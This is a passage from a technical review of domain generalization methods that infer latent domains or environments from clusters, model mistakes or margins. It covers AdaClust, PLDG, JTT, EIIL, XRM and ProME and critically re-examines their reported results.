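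They also conclude that their method outperforms methods that use domain labels. With AlexNet, an older network, it scores 74.38%, compared with 71.20% for the best label-using method in their table. But they took the other scores from separate papers, where the baselines trained on pooled data range from 65.27% to 70.52%, while their own baseline scores 72.25%. Relative to each method's own baseline, theirs gains 2.1 points, while the label-using methods MLDG and CIDDG gain 2.8 and 3.6.

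A cleaner comparison replaces the clusters with the original domain labels and keeps the rest of the method the same. Accuracy is 74.08% with the original labels and 74.38% with the clusters. Matsuura and Harada take this as a sign that inferred domains suit the method better than human ones. But the gap is only 0.3 points, and they don't report the spread between runs. The clusters' advantage also depends on using three of them, the true number of training styles. Accuracy is 73.69% with two clusters and 74.01% with four, both lower than with the original labels.

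PACS is also a favourable test because its recorded domains are styles. The clusters overlapped strongly with those styles and only weakly with the classes. The experiment is good evidence that style clusters can replace style labels, but it provides little evidence about other kinds of domains.

The remaining ablations, all with AlexNet and three clusters, support the choice of features. Clustering the raw output of an early layer instead of its statistics gives 72.48% accuracy, barely more than pooled training. Clustering only once, before training, gives 73.59%. Removing the adversarial loss gives 72.40%, so nearly all of the gain depends on adversarial training with the clusters.

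### Giving the cluster to the classifier

AdaClust, the method of Thomas and colleagues, uses clusters to give the classifier an estimate of the domain as an extra input, rather than to remove domain information from the features. It follows the 2011 predictor $f(P_X,x)$, with a cluster centre in place of the patient's whole sample.

AdaClust trains a pretrained network for one epoch on the new data. It then computes the principal components of the features, which are the directions in which the features vary most, in decreasing order of variation. Thomas and colleagues assume that the first components contain class information, the middle ones domain information, and the last ones noise. They cluster the images using only the middle components and train a classifier $f(\phi(x),\psi_x)$ with the ordinary pooled loss, where $\psi_x$ is the centre of the cluster that contains $x$. The algorithm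 forms new clusters after epochs 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. For a new image it uses the nearest centre, so it doesn't need a batch of images from the new domain.

They checked the assumption on PACS by training small networks to predict the class or the style from different ranges of components. Leaving out the first few components made the class much harder to predict, while the style at first became slightly easier.

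The clusters differ from the original domains, though. Thomas and colleagues set the number of clusters to a multiple of the number of classes. With five clusters per class, PACS has 35 clusters but only three training styles, and accuracy kept rising up to eight per class. For GeoYFCC, which has 1.1 million photos from 62 domains, they used one cluster per class, or about 1,200. A cluster centre is therefore closer to a rough description of the image than to a domain label such as the name of a hospital.

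AdaClust averages 64.9% on the five DomainBed datasets of natural images and drawings, compared with 62.9% for pooled training, 63.8% for CORAL and 64.1% for DA-ERM, an earlier method that gives the classifier information about the recorded domain. Thomas and colleagues write in their abstract that AdaClust achieves its performance "without using domain labels whatsoever", but this is true only of training. They chose the settings by leaving out one domain at a time, which requires the partition. When they added SWAD's weight averaging to both AdaClust and pooled training, AdaClust's lead fell from 2.0 to 0.7 points.

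The results on GeoYFCC are more convincing because the dataset was too large for extensive tuning. AdaClust classified 23.4% of test photos correctly, compared with 22.5% for pooled training, 21.7% for CORAL and 23.5% for DA-ERM.

A further experiment, on the four smaller datasets, separates the parts of the method.

| Variant | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pooled training | 68.0 |
| Random cluster centre as the extra input | 67.1 |
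| Clusters from all components | 68.5 |
| Clusters from the middle components | 69.4 |

The random variant is a control that rules out the possibility that just any extra input would help. Most of the gain depends on removing components, but how many to remove is less clear. On PACS, dropping between 8 and 128 leading components gave the best results, whereas the version in the main benchmark dropped 512.

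Thomas and colleagues also report that AdaClust helps more when the network has had broader pretraining. They give average gains of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.4 points for three versions of the same network, but their figures for the individual datasets average 1.4, 2.1 and 2.0. The gain does seem to be larger with pretraining broader than the standard ImageNet collection, but it does not increase steadily.

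### What the error bound promises

Thomas and colleagues also bound the gap between training error and expected error on new domains. With $K$ clusters, $N$ training domains and $n$ examples per domain, the gap is with probability at least $1-\delta$ of order

$$\left(\frac1K\right)^{1/d_*}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(KN/\delta)}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(nKN/\delta)}{N}}.$$

The first term is the error from using a cluster centre instead of the domain's true average. Here $d_*$ is the number of dimensions the domains occupy in the feature space. Doubling the number of clusters halves this term if $d_*=1$, but lowers it by only 7% if $d_*=10$.

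As in the 2011 bound, the last term shrinks only as the number of real domains, $N$, grows. Dividing the images from five hospitals into 35 clusters leaves $N$ at 5.

The bound also assumes that the features already separate the domains fairly well. Two images are bad neighbours if they share a cluster but the best grouping of whole domains would separate them, or the reverse. The probability of drawing such a pair must shrink quickly as $K$ grows, and a team without domain labels cannot check this. The formal version in the appendix has an extra term and a different exponent, so the exact rate is less certain than the role of each quantity.

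### Partial membership and learned prompts

An image may not belong clearly to one cluster, and some assignments will be wrong. *Compound Domain Generalization via Meta-Knowledge Encoding* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) therefore gives each image a probability of belonging to each latent domain. Its method, COMEN, computes the same style statistics as Matsuura and Harada's, and a small network turns them into probabilities. The main network then normalizes its features separately for each latent domain, subtracting that domain's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. An image with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 contributes to the statistics of both domains in those proportions, so a wrong assignment should do less damage.

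The training loss partly works against this idea. It includes the entropy of the probabilities, which is about 0.61 for $(0.7, 0.3)$ and zero for $(1, 0)$, so training pushes each image towards a single domain. The entropy would also be zero if all images went into the same domain. Chen and colleagues first train the small network on a portion of the images with pseudo-domain labels, which presumably helps prevent this.

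COMEN then computes the average features of each class in each latent domain. With three latent domains and the seven classes of PACS, this gives 21 averages. Further layers learn the relations between these averages, including how different classes relate and how similar one class is across domains. Chen and colleagues report higher accuracy than earlier methods on PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and a collection of digit datasets.

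More recent methods keep one large pretrained network and learn a separate prompt for each cluster. A prompt is a set of numbers that the network receives as additional input. *Prompt-driven Latent Domain Generalization for Medical Image Classification* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Its method, PLDG, clusters the images once, in the fifth epoch, using a vector from the transformer's first layer that summarizes each image. The prompts have one part in common, so images from every cluster help train each prompt. During training, PLDG also blends pairs of images from different clusters to reduce the effect of wrong cluster assignments. For a new image, a small network sets the weight of each prompt.

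Li and colleagues do something similar with CLIP, a model that matches images to text, without changing its weights. They train a small network to produce features from which a second network cannot predict the class, then cluster these features into three latent domains. At prediction time, each prompt's weight depends on how similar the image is to the centre of that prompt's cluster.

Across OfficeHome, PACS, TerraIncognita and a smaller version of DomainNet, their method averages 78.85%. CLIP without training on these datasets averages 74.05%, but CoOp, which learns one prompt for all the data, already reaches 77.92%. CoCoOp, which also uses no domain labels, reaches 78.41%. Methods that use domain labels still do better where results are available. DDSPL leads by 0.4 to 1.3 points on three of the datasets, and CLIPCEIL leads by 5.3 points on TerraIncognita.

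It isn't clear that the model benefits from knowing which cluster an image resembles. On OfficeHome, giving all three prompts equal weight lowers accuracy only from 85.13% to 85.05%, so the prompts seem to work mainly as an ensemble. Choosing the prompt better might help more on TerraIncognita. Always picking a prompt that classifies the image correctly, when one exists, would raise accuracy by 12.05 points there, compared with 2.98 points on OfficeHome. Li and colleagues suggest that one prompt may be good at infrared images taken at night while the others fail on them. Some of the 12-point gain is due to chance, because at least one of three prompts is more likely to guess correctly than a single prompt.

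### Clusters compared with recorded domains

Several of these papers compare a method that uses clusters with the same or a closely related method that uses recorded domains.

| Test | Pooled or single-prompt training | Clusters | Recorded domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matsuura and Harada, PACS with AlexNet | 72.25 | 74.38 | 74.08 |
| Thomas and colleagues, five datasets | 62.9 | 64.9 | 64.1 |
| Thomas and colleagues, GeoYFCC | 22.5 | 23.4 | 23.5 |
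| Yan and colleagues, skin cancer | 78.15 | 83.68 | 84.43 |
| Yan and colleagues, diabetic eye disease | 65.94 | 67.58 | 66.52 |
| Yan and colleagues, tumour slides | 73.1 | 84.3 | 86.4 |
| Li and colleagues, OfficeHome | 83.52 | 85.13 | 84.53 |

The skin cancer row gives the area under the ROC curve, a ranking score on which 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, and the other rows give percent accuracy. Clusters score higher in four rows and recorded domains in three. The largest gap, 2.1 points, is in favour of recorded domains. Methods of this type therefore seem to lose little performance on average when the partition is unavailable.

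The gains over pooled training may not come from the clusters. For the skin images, Yan and colleagues raised the score from 78.15 to 81.55 by adding one prompt per cluster, and to 83.68 with their other components. They did not test prompts for random groups of images, so the added prompts might have helped even if the clusters were not meaningful. Neither Matsuura and Harada nor Li and colleagues reported such a test.

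The tumour-slide experiment also used domain labels to select the model. Yan and colleagues trained PLDG on three hospitals, chose the model by its accuracy on a fourth, and tested it on a fifth. PLDG needed no hospital labels during training, but choosing the model required knowing which slides came from the fourth hospital. For the skin images, they chose the model using held-out images from the training data, which needs no domain labels.

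Yan and colleagues also varied how misleading the spurious features were in skin images. Artefacts such as rulers and ink marks correlated with the diagnosis in training, and at the highest level of bias the correlation was reversed in the test images. Pooled training did better than PLDG at the two lowest levels. PLDG was 6.13 points ahead at the highest, and the version with recorded artefacts was even more robust. Recorded domains may matter most when the spurious correlation changes a lot between training and test.

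### When the clusters follow the label

In crowd counting, clusters can track the quantity the model should predict. *Granular Ball Guided Stable Latent Domain Discovery for Domain-General Crowd Counting* divides a single source dataset into pseudo-domains. The motivation is that clusters of individual images are unstable. The features change throughout training, and a few unusual images can move a cluster centre, so an image may switch pseudo-domains from one epoch to the next.

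The proposed method first divides the images into many small, compact groups, called granular balls. It splits a group in two, checks how far the images are from their new centres, and repeats. It then runs k-means on the centres of the balls, and each image gets the pseudo-domain of its ball. Unusual images have less influence because the method averages them with their neighbours first. The rule for accepting a split is rather weak, because the published threshold of 1.05 allows a split even if the new groups are slightly looser than the old one. The limit on the number of rounds therefore probably largely determines how far the splitting goes.

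The table shows the average error in the number of people per image on two of the six transfers tested. ShanghaiTech A contains dense crowds, ShanghaiTech B sparser ones, and QNRF very varied ones.

| How the images are grouped | Trained on A, tested on B | Trained on B, tested on QNRF |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 12.8 | 169.2 |
| K-means | 12.9 | 166.1 |
| Granular balls | 11.1 | 160.3 |

Ordinary k-means is no better than random groups on the first transfer and only slightly better on the second. Granular balls reduce the error, but the paper measures stability only through these errors, not by counting how many images change groups between epochs.

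The clusters also separate images by crowd size. On QNRF, the median number of people per image is 1,950 higher in the most crowded cluster than in the least crowded one. The difference is 1,625 for k-means and 72 for random groups. The paper treats this as evidence that the clusters are meaningful, since sparse and dense crowds look different. But the number of people is the label, so these clusters are like clusters that follow class in a classification task.

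One of the training losses pulls the average features of each cluster towards the overall average. Removing it raised the error from 11.1 to 13.9 on the first transfer, so the loss helped there, even though it should make crowd size harder to read from the features if the clusters differ in crowd size. The model predicts a density at each position and adds them up, so it may be able to count well even if the image-wide averages reveal little about the total.

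### When domains do not differ in style

The four photo collections in VLCS differ more in camera and composition than in style. On this dataset, Matsuura and Harada's method scores between 73.53% and 73.88%, depending on the number of clusters, while pooled training scores 73.39%. The gain is at most half a point, compared with 2.1 points on PACS with the same network.

Yan and colleagues tested the same method on medical images, where it scored below pooled training on the eye images (63.58% against 65.94%) and on the tumour slides (70.2% against 73.1%). Part of the difference may come from the network, since this method needs a convolutional network and the others used a vision transformer.

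In PLDG, the clusters match neither the classes nor the recorded domains. The recorded domains of the skin images are dark corners, hair, gel bubbles, rulers and clean images, whereas the clusters correspond to ink marks, dark corners, dark skin and light skin. Clusters from the transformer's last layer, by contrast, largely followed the diagnosis. The recorded domain labels also contain errors, because automatic classifiers produced them.

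Style can also be the invariant feature, as colour is in MCOLOR. A method that clusters those digits by colour and then removes the differences between clusters would discard the only feature that still works in the new domain.

Clustering cannot recover domains that the inputs contain no information about. When five annotators rate the same sentence differently, the five examples have identical inputs, so any clustering of the inputs puts them together. AdaClust has the same limitation because its extra input $\psi_x$ depends only on $x$. Its error limit is therefore $R^*_{\text{pool}}$, the same as for CORAL and group DRO. A cluster centre can make a good rule easier to learn, but it cannot add information about who labelled the sentence.

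### The number of clusters

K-means requires choosing $K$ in advance, but the choice seems to matter little on PACS, where Matsuura and Harada found no clear relation between the number of clusters and accuracy. Yan and colleagues tried two to five clusters on skin and eye images and got the best results with four, but their method outperformed most others at every setting.

In crowd counting, the number of clusters can matter more than the choice of method. *Granular Ball Guided Stable Latent Domain Discovery for Domain-General Crowd Counting* reports an average error of 97.5 people per image with three clusters when training on ShanghaiTech B and testing on ShanghaiTech A, the best result in its comparison. The error is 119.3 with four clusters, worse than five of the competing methods, and 117.4 with five clusters. Three of the four errors reported for four clusters with this training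 set also appear in another table, for a model without one of the losses, so there may be a copying mistake. The result for five clusters still suggests that the sensitivity to the number of clusters is real.

To choose the number of clusters, the paper proposes starting from the fourth root of the number of training images and trying a few values nearby. For the 1,201 training images of QNRF this gives 5.9, and six clusters did best. But the paper compares the nearby values by their errors on the target datasets, which a team would not have before deployment. The rule narrows the search to about three candidates, and on ShanghaiTech A the errors of the best and worst of three differed by 22 people per image.

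## Inferring environments from a model's mistakes

A classifier that relies on a spurious feature makes mistakes where the feature points to the wrong class. Several methods therefore train a classifier on the pooled data, note which training examples it gets wrong, and use these mistakes in place of domain labels. Unlike clustering, these methods can work when the domains look alike, but only if the first classifier has learned the spurious feature.

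About 73% of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds show landbirds on land, 22% show waterbirds on water, 4% show landbirds on water and 1% show waterbirds on land. Pezeshki and colleagues list the same four percentages but seem to have swapped the two kinds of bird, since *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* gives waterbirds on land as the smallest group, with 56 images.

A classifier that used only the background would classify about 95% of these pictures correctly and misclassify the 5% in which the bird and background don't match. Splitting each class into correct and incorrect predictions would recover all four groups, which group DRO could use as if someone had labelled the backgrounds.

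A real network usually learns more than the background. In the Waterbirds experiment of *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, the model trained on pooled data reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures, so there were no mistakes to sort. Methods of this type differ mainly in how they stop the first model from learning too much.

### Easy features come first

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, tested when a misleading correlation does harm. They coloured handwritten digits so that the colour matched the digit in 99% of the training images, then tested on images where the two were unrelated. A network trained to name the digit scored 50.3%, compared with 96.4% after training on images without the correlation. A network trained to name the colour scored 99.97% despite the same correlation. Results were similar for photographs with different types of image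 corruption. The correlation made networks much worse at recognising the objects but hardly affected how well they recognised the corruptions.

They conclude that a correlation does harm only if the spurious feature is easier to learn than the intended one. In that case, the loss on images that fit the correlation quickly drops to almost zero during training, while the loss on the exceptions rises at first and falls only later. The two losses are almost indistinguishable when the spurious feature is harder to learn.

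Their method, LfF, trains two networks at the same time. One network is meant to be biased, and its loss is

$$\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q},$$

where $p$ is the probability it gives to the correct class and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is $p^{\,q}$ times the gradient of the ordinary cross-entropy. With $q=0.5$, an image with $p=0.81$ has a weight of 0.9, and an image with $p=0.01$ has a weight of 0.1. The biased network therefore learns mostly from images it already finds easy.

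The other network, which should end up unbiased, weights each image by

$$\frac{\mathrm{CE}_B}{\mathrm{CE}_B+\mathrm{CE}_D},$$

where $\mathrm{CE}_B$ and $\mathrm{CE}_D$ are the cross-entropy losses of the biased and the debiased network. Suppose that, for a waterbird on land, the biased network gives the correct class a probability of 5% and the debiased network 50%. The weight is then 0.81. For a landbird on land, with probabilities of 99% and 90%, it is 0.09.

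When the colour matched the digit in 95% of training images, LfF raised accuracy on images whose colour was unrelated to the digit from 77.6% under pooled training to 85.4%. When the colour matched in 99.5% of training images, LfF raised accuracy from 35.3% to 63.4%. Group DRO, which had the colour labels, scored 84.5% and 59.7%, so LfF did slightly better even without them.

Wrong class labels are a problem for this approach. Nam and colleagues compare their loss curves to an earlier finding that networks learn randomly labelled examples late, so a late-learned example may be an exception or a labelling error. Suppose 5% of the bird pictures have an unusual background and 5% of all class labels are wrong at random. A classifier that uses only the background then disagrees with the label in 9.5% of pictures, and half of those are mislabelled. Giving the mislabelled pictures extra weight teaches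 the next model the wrong answers. This may partly explain why LfF reached only 21.2% on the version of Colored MNIST that Lin and colleagues used, where a quarter of the labels do not match the digit.

### Training twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a simpler procedure. JTT trains an ordinary network for a limited number of steps and collects the training examples it misclassifies in an error set $E$. It then trains a final network by minimizing

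$$\lambda\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\ell\big(f(x),y\big)\;+\sum_{(x,y)\notin E}\ell\big(f(x),y\big).$$

In practice, each example in $E$ appears $\lambda$ times per epoch and every other example once. JTT stops training the first network early to keep its complexity low, rather than deliberately biasing it. This relies on the assumption that a network of sufficiently low complexity fits the groups that follow the spurious correlation but not the exceptions.

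The right value of $\lambda$ depends on the group sizes. Suppose the error set is exactly the 5% of Waterbirds pictures with unusual backgrounds. The table shows how likely a picture is to contain a waterbird, given its background, after the extra weighting.

| $\lambda$ | Waterbird, given water | Waterbird, given land |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (pooled training) | 85% | 1% |
| 5 | 52% | 6% |
| 20 | 22% | 22% |
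| 50 | 10% | 41% |

At $\lambda=20$ the background contains almost no information about the bird, so the final network has to use the bird itself. A much smaller value leaves the old correlation in place, and a much larger one reverses it. A team without background labels can't calculate the right value in this way, because it doesn't know the four shares.

Liu and colleagues tested JTT on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. On average, worst-group accuracy was 16.2 points higher than with pooled training, and overall accuracy was 4.2 points lower. JTT closed 75% of the gap between pooled training and group DRO. However, Liu and colleagues chose $\lambda$ and the stopping point using validation data with group labels. Pezeshki and colleagues report that JTT averages 76.2% with such labels and 58.9% without them.

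JTT also did substantially better than CVaR DRO, which minimizes the average loss over the fixed fraction of examples with the highest current loss. This set changes throughout training, whereas JTT keeps its error set fixed.

### Splitting the data to break invariance

EIIL, the method of *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, reverses the usual roles in IRM. IRM keeps the environments fixed and looks for a model with a low penalty. EIIL keeps a reference model $\Phi$ fixed and looks for the environments that give it the highest penalty. Let $q_i(e)$ be the probability of assigning example $i$ to environment $e$. With two environments, EIIL solves

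$$\max_{q}\;\sum_{e=1}^{2}\left|\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i(e)\,\ell\big(w\,\Phi(x_i),y_i\big)\Big|_{w=1}\right|.$$

It then discards the reference model and trains a new one on the inferred environments, using IRM or group DRO.

Colored MNIST illustrates what this search finds. Code colour and label as $+1$ or $-1$, use the squared error, and let the reference model's score be $a$ times the colour. Colour agrees with the label in 85% of the pooled images, so the best $a$ is 0.7. The derivative for one image is then

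$$2a(a-1)=-0.42\quad\text{if they agree},\qquad 2a(a+1)=2.38\quad\text{if they disagree.}$$

These terms cancel over the whole dataset, because $0.85\times(-0.42)+0.15\times2.38=0$. The penalty is largest when all the negative terms are in one environment and all the positive terms are in the other. EIIL therefore separates images whose colour agrees with the label from images whose colour does not, which is the same as separating the reference model's correct predictions from its mistakes.

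With this split, each environment contributes 0.357 to the penalty. The environments recorded in the dataset, where colour agrees with the label in 80% and 90% of images, contribute only 0.07 each. The penalty for using colour is therefore about five times as large with the inferred environments. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* reports 68.4% accuracy on Colored MNIST for EIIL with IRM and 65.5% for IRM with the recorded environments, although both figures have an uncertainty of more than two points.

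The calculation assumes a reference model that uses only colour. The paper tests this assumption by varying the share of digits with a wrong label, which changes how well shape predicts the label. When more than 20% of the labels were wrong, ordinary training produced a reference model that used colour, and EIIL matched or beat IRM. Between 10% and 20%, EIIL was worse than IRM but better than pooled training. Below 10%, the reference model learned shape, so EIIL separated the images by shape and failed. When the reference model was programmed to use only colour, EIIL did well at every level of label noise, so its failures on this dataset come from the reference model and not from the search for environments.

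On Waterbirds, a partly trained reference model worked better than a fully trained one, probably because networks learn the background early. EIIL with group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for group DRO with recorded groups. Average accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 96.9%. On CivilComments, which has 269,038 training comments, the search converged too slowly, so a faster rule replaced it, which amounted to separating correct from incorrect predictions. Worst-group accuracy rose from 61.6% to 67.0%, compared with 69.8% for recorded groups.

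EIIL also did much better than pooled training at predicting from census data whether a person's income was above $50,000. The data were constructed so that race and sex predicted income in the training set and the relation was reversed in the test set. Pooled training scored 31.1%, EIIL scored 78.8%, and ARL, which reweights individual examples, scored 61.3%.

### Two networks that mislead each other

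Without group labels, it is difficult to tell when to stop training the first model. Pezeshki and colleagues found that earlier methods of environment discovery reached 79% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with the best stopping point and 68% without early stopping. Their own method, XRM, does not need early stopping.

XRM trains two networks, called twins, and randomly assigns each training example to one of them, so the other does not learn from it. A network can memorize the label of a waterbird on land if it trains on that example, but not if the example is held out. Mistakes on held-out examples are therefore better evidence of a spurious feature than mistakes on training examples.

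Holding examples out is not enough, because a twin may learn enough about birds to classify some of the unusual pictures correctly. XRM therefore makes the twins worse during training. At each step, it looks at the class that the held-out twin predicts for an example. It changes the example's label to that class with probability

$$\Big(p-\frac1C\Big)\frac{C}{C-1},$$

where $p$ is the held-out twin's probability for its prediction and $C$ is the number of classes. With two classes this equals $2p-1$, so a prediction at 95% replaces the label with probability 0.9, and one at 50% never does. If a twin confidently calls a waterbird on land a landbird, XRM will probably relabel the picture as a landbird, and the other twin will learn from the false label. Each twin thereby strengthens the other's reliance on the background.

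After training, XRM compares the twins' predictions with the original labels. It puts an example in one environment if either twin gets it wrong and in the other if both get it right. This rule also works for validation examples, which neither twin has trained on. Each combination of environment and class label is then a group for group DRO.

The twins have their own settings, such as the learning rate. XRM chooses the settings that leave the most changed labels at the end of training, excluding any that leave every example of a class misclassified. On Waterbirds, more changed labels correlated with higher worst-group accuracy later, and almost all the changed labels belonged to the two smallest groups. Pezeshki and colleagues tried removing the held-out examples and the label changes, and found that both were essential.

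They also tested directly whether the twins rely on the spurious feature, using images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a piece of clothing in the bottom half. The clothing always determined the class, and the digit matched it in 99% of training images. Erasing the digit had a strong but incomplete effect on an ordinary network, because it also used the clothing. The XRM twins used almost only the digit. For a network trained with group DRO on the inferred environments, erasing the digit hardly changed the scores. Its worst-group accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 50.7% for pooled training and 85.3% for group DRO with the true groups.

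### How close XRM comes to recorded groups

On Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, group DRO averages 80.4% worst-group accuracy with XRM's groups and 80.5% with human-labeled groups. The next table adds three datasets and two simpler ways to use the groups. Reweighting gives every group the same total weight, and subsampling discards examples until all groups are the same size. All figures are worst-group accuracies averaged over ten runs.

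| Dataset | Group DRO, XRM | Group DRO, human | Reweighting, XRM | Reweighting, human | Subsampling, XRM | Subsampling, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.1 | 86.5 | 82.0 | 87.3 | 77.7 | 87.1 |
| CelebA | 89.1 | 88.3 | 81.1 | 82.6 | 81.1 | 83.9 |
| MultiNLI | 72.1 | 73.4 | 70.2 | 71.3 | 72.0 | 52.4 |
| CivilComments | 72.2 | 73.8 | 72.2 | 73.4 | 44.6 | 71.1 |
| MetaShift | 77.5 | 80.3 | 74.2 | 76.3 | 77.6 | 77.0 |
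| ImageNetBG | 78.2 | 78.2 | 78.8 | 79.0 | 77.2 | 78.8 |
| Colored MNIST | 69.7 | 10.1 | 69.4 | 10.3 | 65.2 | 9.9 |

Group DRO scores lower with XRM's labels than with human labels, by 1.3 points on MultiNLI, 1.6 on CivilComments and 2.8 on MetaShift, a small image dataset. The MultiNLI gap may well be noise, given how much group DRO's results vary there. The other two gaps are larger than the reported deviations. On ImageNetBG, which tests reliance on backgrounds, pooled training already scores 78.4%, so neither XRM's labels nor human labels help.

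XRM seems to depend somewhat on group DRO. With reweighting, human labels beat XRM's groups on every dataset except Colored MNIST, and by an average of 2.3 points on the four main datasets. With subsampling on CivilComments, XRM's groups give 44.6%, compared with 65.4% for class labels alone.

Over seven datasets, group DRO averages 78.1% with XRM and 70.1% with human labels. XRM leads because of Colored MNIST, and without that dataset human labels average 80.1% and XRM 79.5%. In Colored MNIST, colour helps predict the label in every group defined by the recorded environments, while XRM separates digits with the expected colour from those with the unexpected one.

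XRM's advantage over other methods without group labels is smaller than Pezeshki and colleagues suggest. On the four main datasets, their table lists BAM (bias amplification) at 79.8%, only 0.6 points behind XRM, yet they describe JTT, at 58.9%, as the second-best such method. BAM gives each training example an adjustable term that absorbs the quickly learned spurious correlation. It is seven points better than XRM on CivilComments and nine points worse on CelebA. BAM's figures come from its original paper, so the experimental conditions may differ.

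XRM can also help find a spurious correlation that nobody has labelled. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs without recorded environments, the planes that the twins classified correctly were mostly against blue sky, and the correctly classified deer were mostly in green landscapes. The misclassified planes and deer had less typical backgrounds.

### Four versions of Colored MNIST

The theorem of Lin and colleagues applies to XRM, and Pezeshki and colleagues test this. Alongside CMNIST and MCOLOR, they use two added datasets in which shape agrees with the label more often than colour does. In all four datasets, the spurious feature agrees with the label in only 10% of test images. The table shows how often each feature agrees with the label in the pooled training data, followed by test accuracy.

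| Version | Invariant feature | Shape agrees | Colour agrees | Pooled training | XRM with group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMNIST | Shape | 75% | 85% | 37% | 71% |
| MCOLOR | Colour | 75% | 85% | 85% | 57% |
| InverseCMNIST | Shape | 85% | 75% | 67% | 82% |
| InverseMCOLOR | Colour | 85% | 75% | 75% | 40% |

XRM does better than pooled training when shape, the harder feature to learn, is invariant, and worse when colour is. The pooled data for CMNIST and MCOLOR are identical, as are those for the two inverse versions, so a team cannot tell from the training data which method to use. Averaged over all four versions, pooled training scores 66% and XRM 62.5%.

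Results on InverseCMNIST show that XRM and EIIL make different assumptions. Shape is more predictive than colour there, and EIIL with an ordinary reference model fails when the gap is large enough. XRM still reaches 82%, presumably because its twins rely on colour even though it is less reliable. XRM therefore needs the spurious feature to be easier to learn, but not necessarily more predictive. EIIL's failure on MCOLOR, where it scored 17.8%, is the same kind of error as XRM's.

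XRM's assumption seems reasonable for the tissue images, because a purple tint is easier to learn than the shape of cell nuclei and a pathologist would not want a diagnosis to depend on the tint. The assumption would be bad for photographs of urine test strips that change colour when sugar is present. The colour is both the easiest feature to learn and the correct one, so XRM would treat mislabelled strips as a group that needs special attention.

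### ProME and the refitted last layer

Later methods often infer groups and then correct the classifier. AFR (automatic feature reweighting), for example, trains a network briefly and then refits only its last layer, giving more weight to the examples the network misclassified.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, a preprint from August 2026, use similarity to a class average instead of outright mistakes. After a short period of ordinary training, they compute the average feature vector of each class, called its prototype. Each example then gets a margin,

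$$s(x,y)=\cos\big(\phi(x),\mu_y\big)-\cos\big(\phi(x),\mu_{y'}\big),$$

where $\mu_y$ is the prototype of its own class and $\mu_{y'}$ that of the other class. A waterbird on land should have a low margin if the network has learned backgrounds, because its features are then similar to those of landbirds. ProME puts the half of the examples with the lowest margins in one environment and the rest in the other, and continues training with the penalties of IRMv1 and V-REx.

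Because the split is at the median, neither environment can be empty, even if the network makes no mistakes. But the split is much less clean than one based on errors. Exceptions make up only about 5% of the Waterbirds training set, so they can make up at most 10% of the lower half. Wang and colleagues report that 68% of the low-margin environment conflicts with the background, but this figure must describe the test pictures, where such conflicts are common. In training, background and bird still agree in at least 90% of the low-margin environment. The penalty therefore relies on a much smaller difference between environments than in EIIL's ideal split, where background and bird agree in all of one environment and none of the other.

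In its last stage, ProME discards the classifier on top of the network and fits a new one on validation data with group labels, giving each group equal weight. It does this for several saved versions of the network and keeps the best. ProME therefore needs no group labels for the training data, but it uses the validation set's group labels to fit part of the final model.

ProME's worst-group accuracy is 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on CivilComments, an average of 87.0%. GSR, the best competitor that is also allowed to fit on validation data with group labels, averages 83.9%, and XRM with group DRO averages 83.1% on the same datasets without group labels. Wang and colleagues took the competitors' figures from earlier papers, so these comparisons are not controlled.

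The inferred environments do not seem to explain the gain. The table below shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when one part of ProME changes, before and after fitting the new classifier.

| Variant | Before refitting | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| ProME | 78.85 | 90.34 |
| Split by loss instead of margin | 81.15 | 91.59 |
| No invariance penalty | 72.95 | 90.71 |
| Margins from a separate, fixed network | 68.95 | 90.60 |

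The penalty adds almost six points before refitting but makes no measurable difference afterwards, since each result has a standard deviation of one to two points. Deep feature reweighting, which fits a new last layer on an ordinary network, gets 92.9% on Waterbirds, almost the same as ProME's 93.1%.

On CivilComments, ProME is 8.6 points ahead of deep feature reweighting. But in a test with shorter training, similar variants of ProME differed by only 0.34 points there after refitting, so the gain probably comes from something the variants share. One candidate is choosing among several saved networks, which raised accuracy on CelebA from 86.9% with one network to between 89.3% and 89.9%.

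### Rare groups and new domains

Most of these experiments test subpopulation shift. Even in Colored MNIST, where the relation between colour and label reverses at test time, every combination of shape, colour and label occurs in training. A method can succeed on such tests by finding the rare combinations and giving them more weight.

Inferring environments from a model's mistakes works only if the training data contain enough exceptions to the misleading correlation. In Nam and colleagues' experiments, LfF's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 63.4% as the share of digits with an unexpected colour fell from 5% to 0.5%. If a purple tint identified every tumour in all five hospitals, a classifier that used only the tint would make no mistakes that could reveal the problem.

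A new domain can also contain inputs unlike any in training. Mistakes on images from five hospitals may show that a model relies on tint, but not how images from a sixth hospital's scanner will look. When Pezeshki and colleagues tried XRM with CORAL on unseen image styles, the inferred domains helped much less than they did on rare groups.

XRM also does not try to recover the original domains. It always creates two environments, based on how hard the examples are, even though PACS has three training styles when photos are held out. For houses, the environments partly follow style, with one containing 97% of the art paintings, 42% of the cartoons and none of the sketches. For dogs, all the images are in the same environment, regardless of style.

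## Using time, place and other metadata in place of a partition

Tissue slides usually come with a date, and satellite images with coordinates. These are not domain labels, but they can carry information about how the data changed between sources. Lin and colleagues proved that the invariant features cannot be identified from inputs and labels alone, but their theorem does not rule out identifying them with the help of an auxiliary variable. Their method, ZIN, uses such a variable to learn a partition.

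### How ZIN learns a partition

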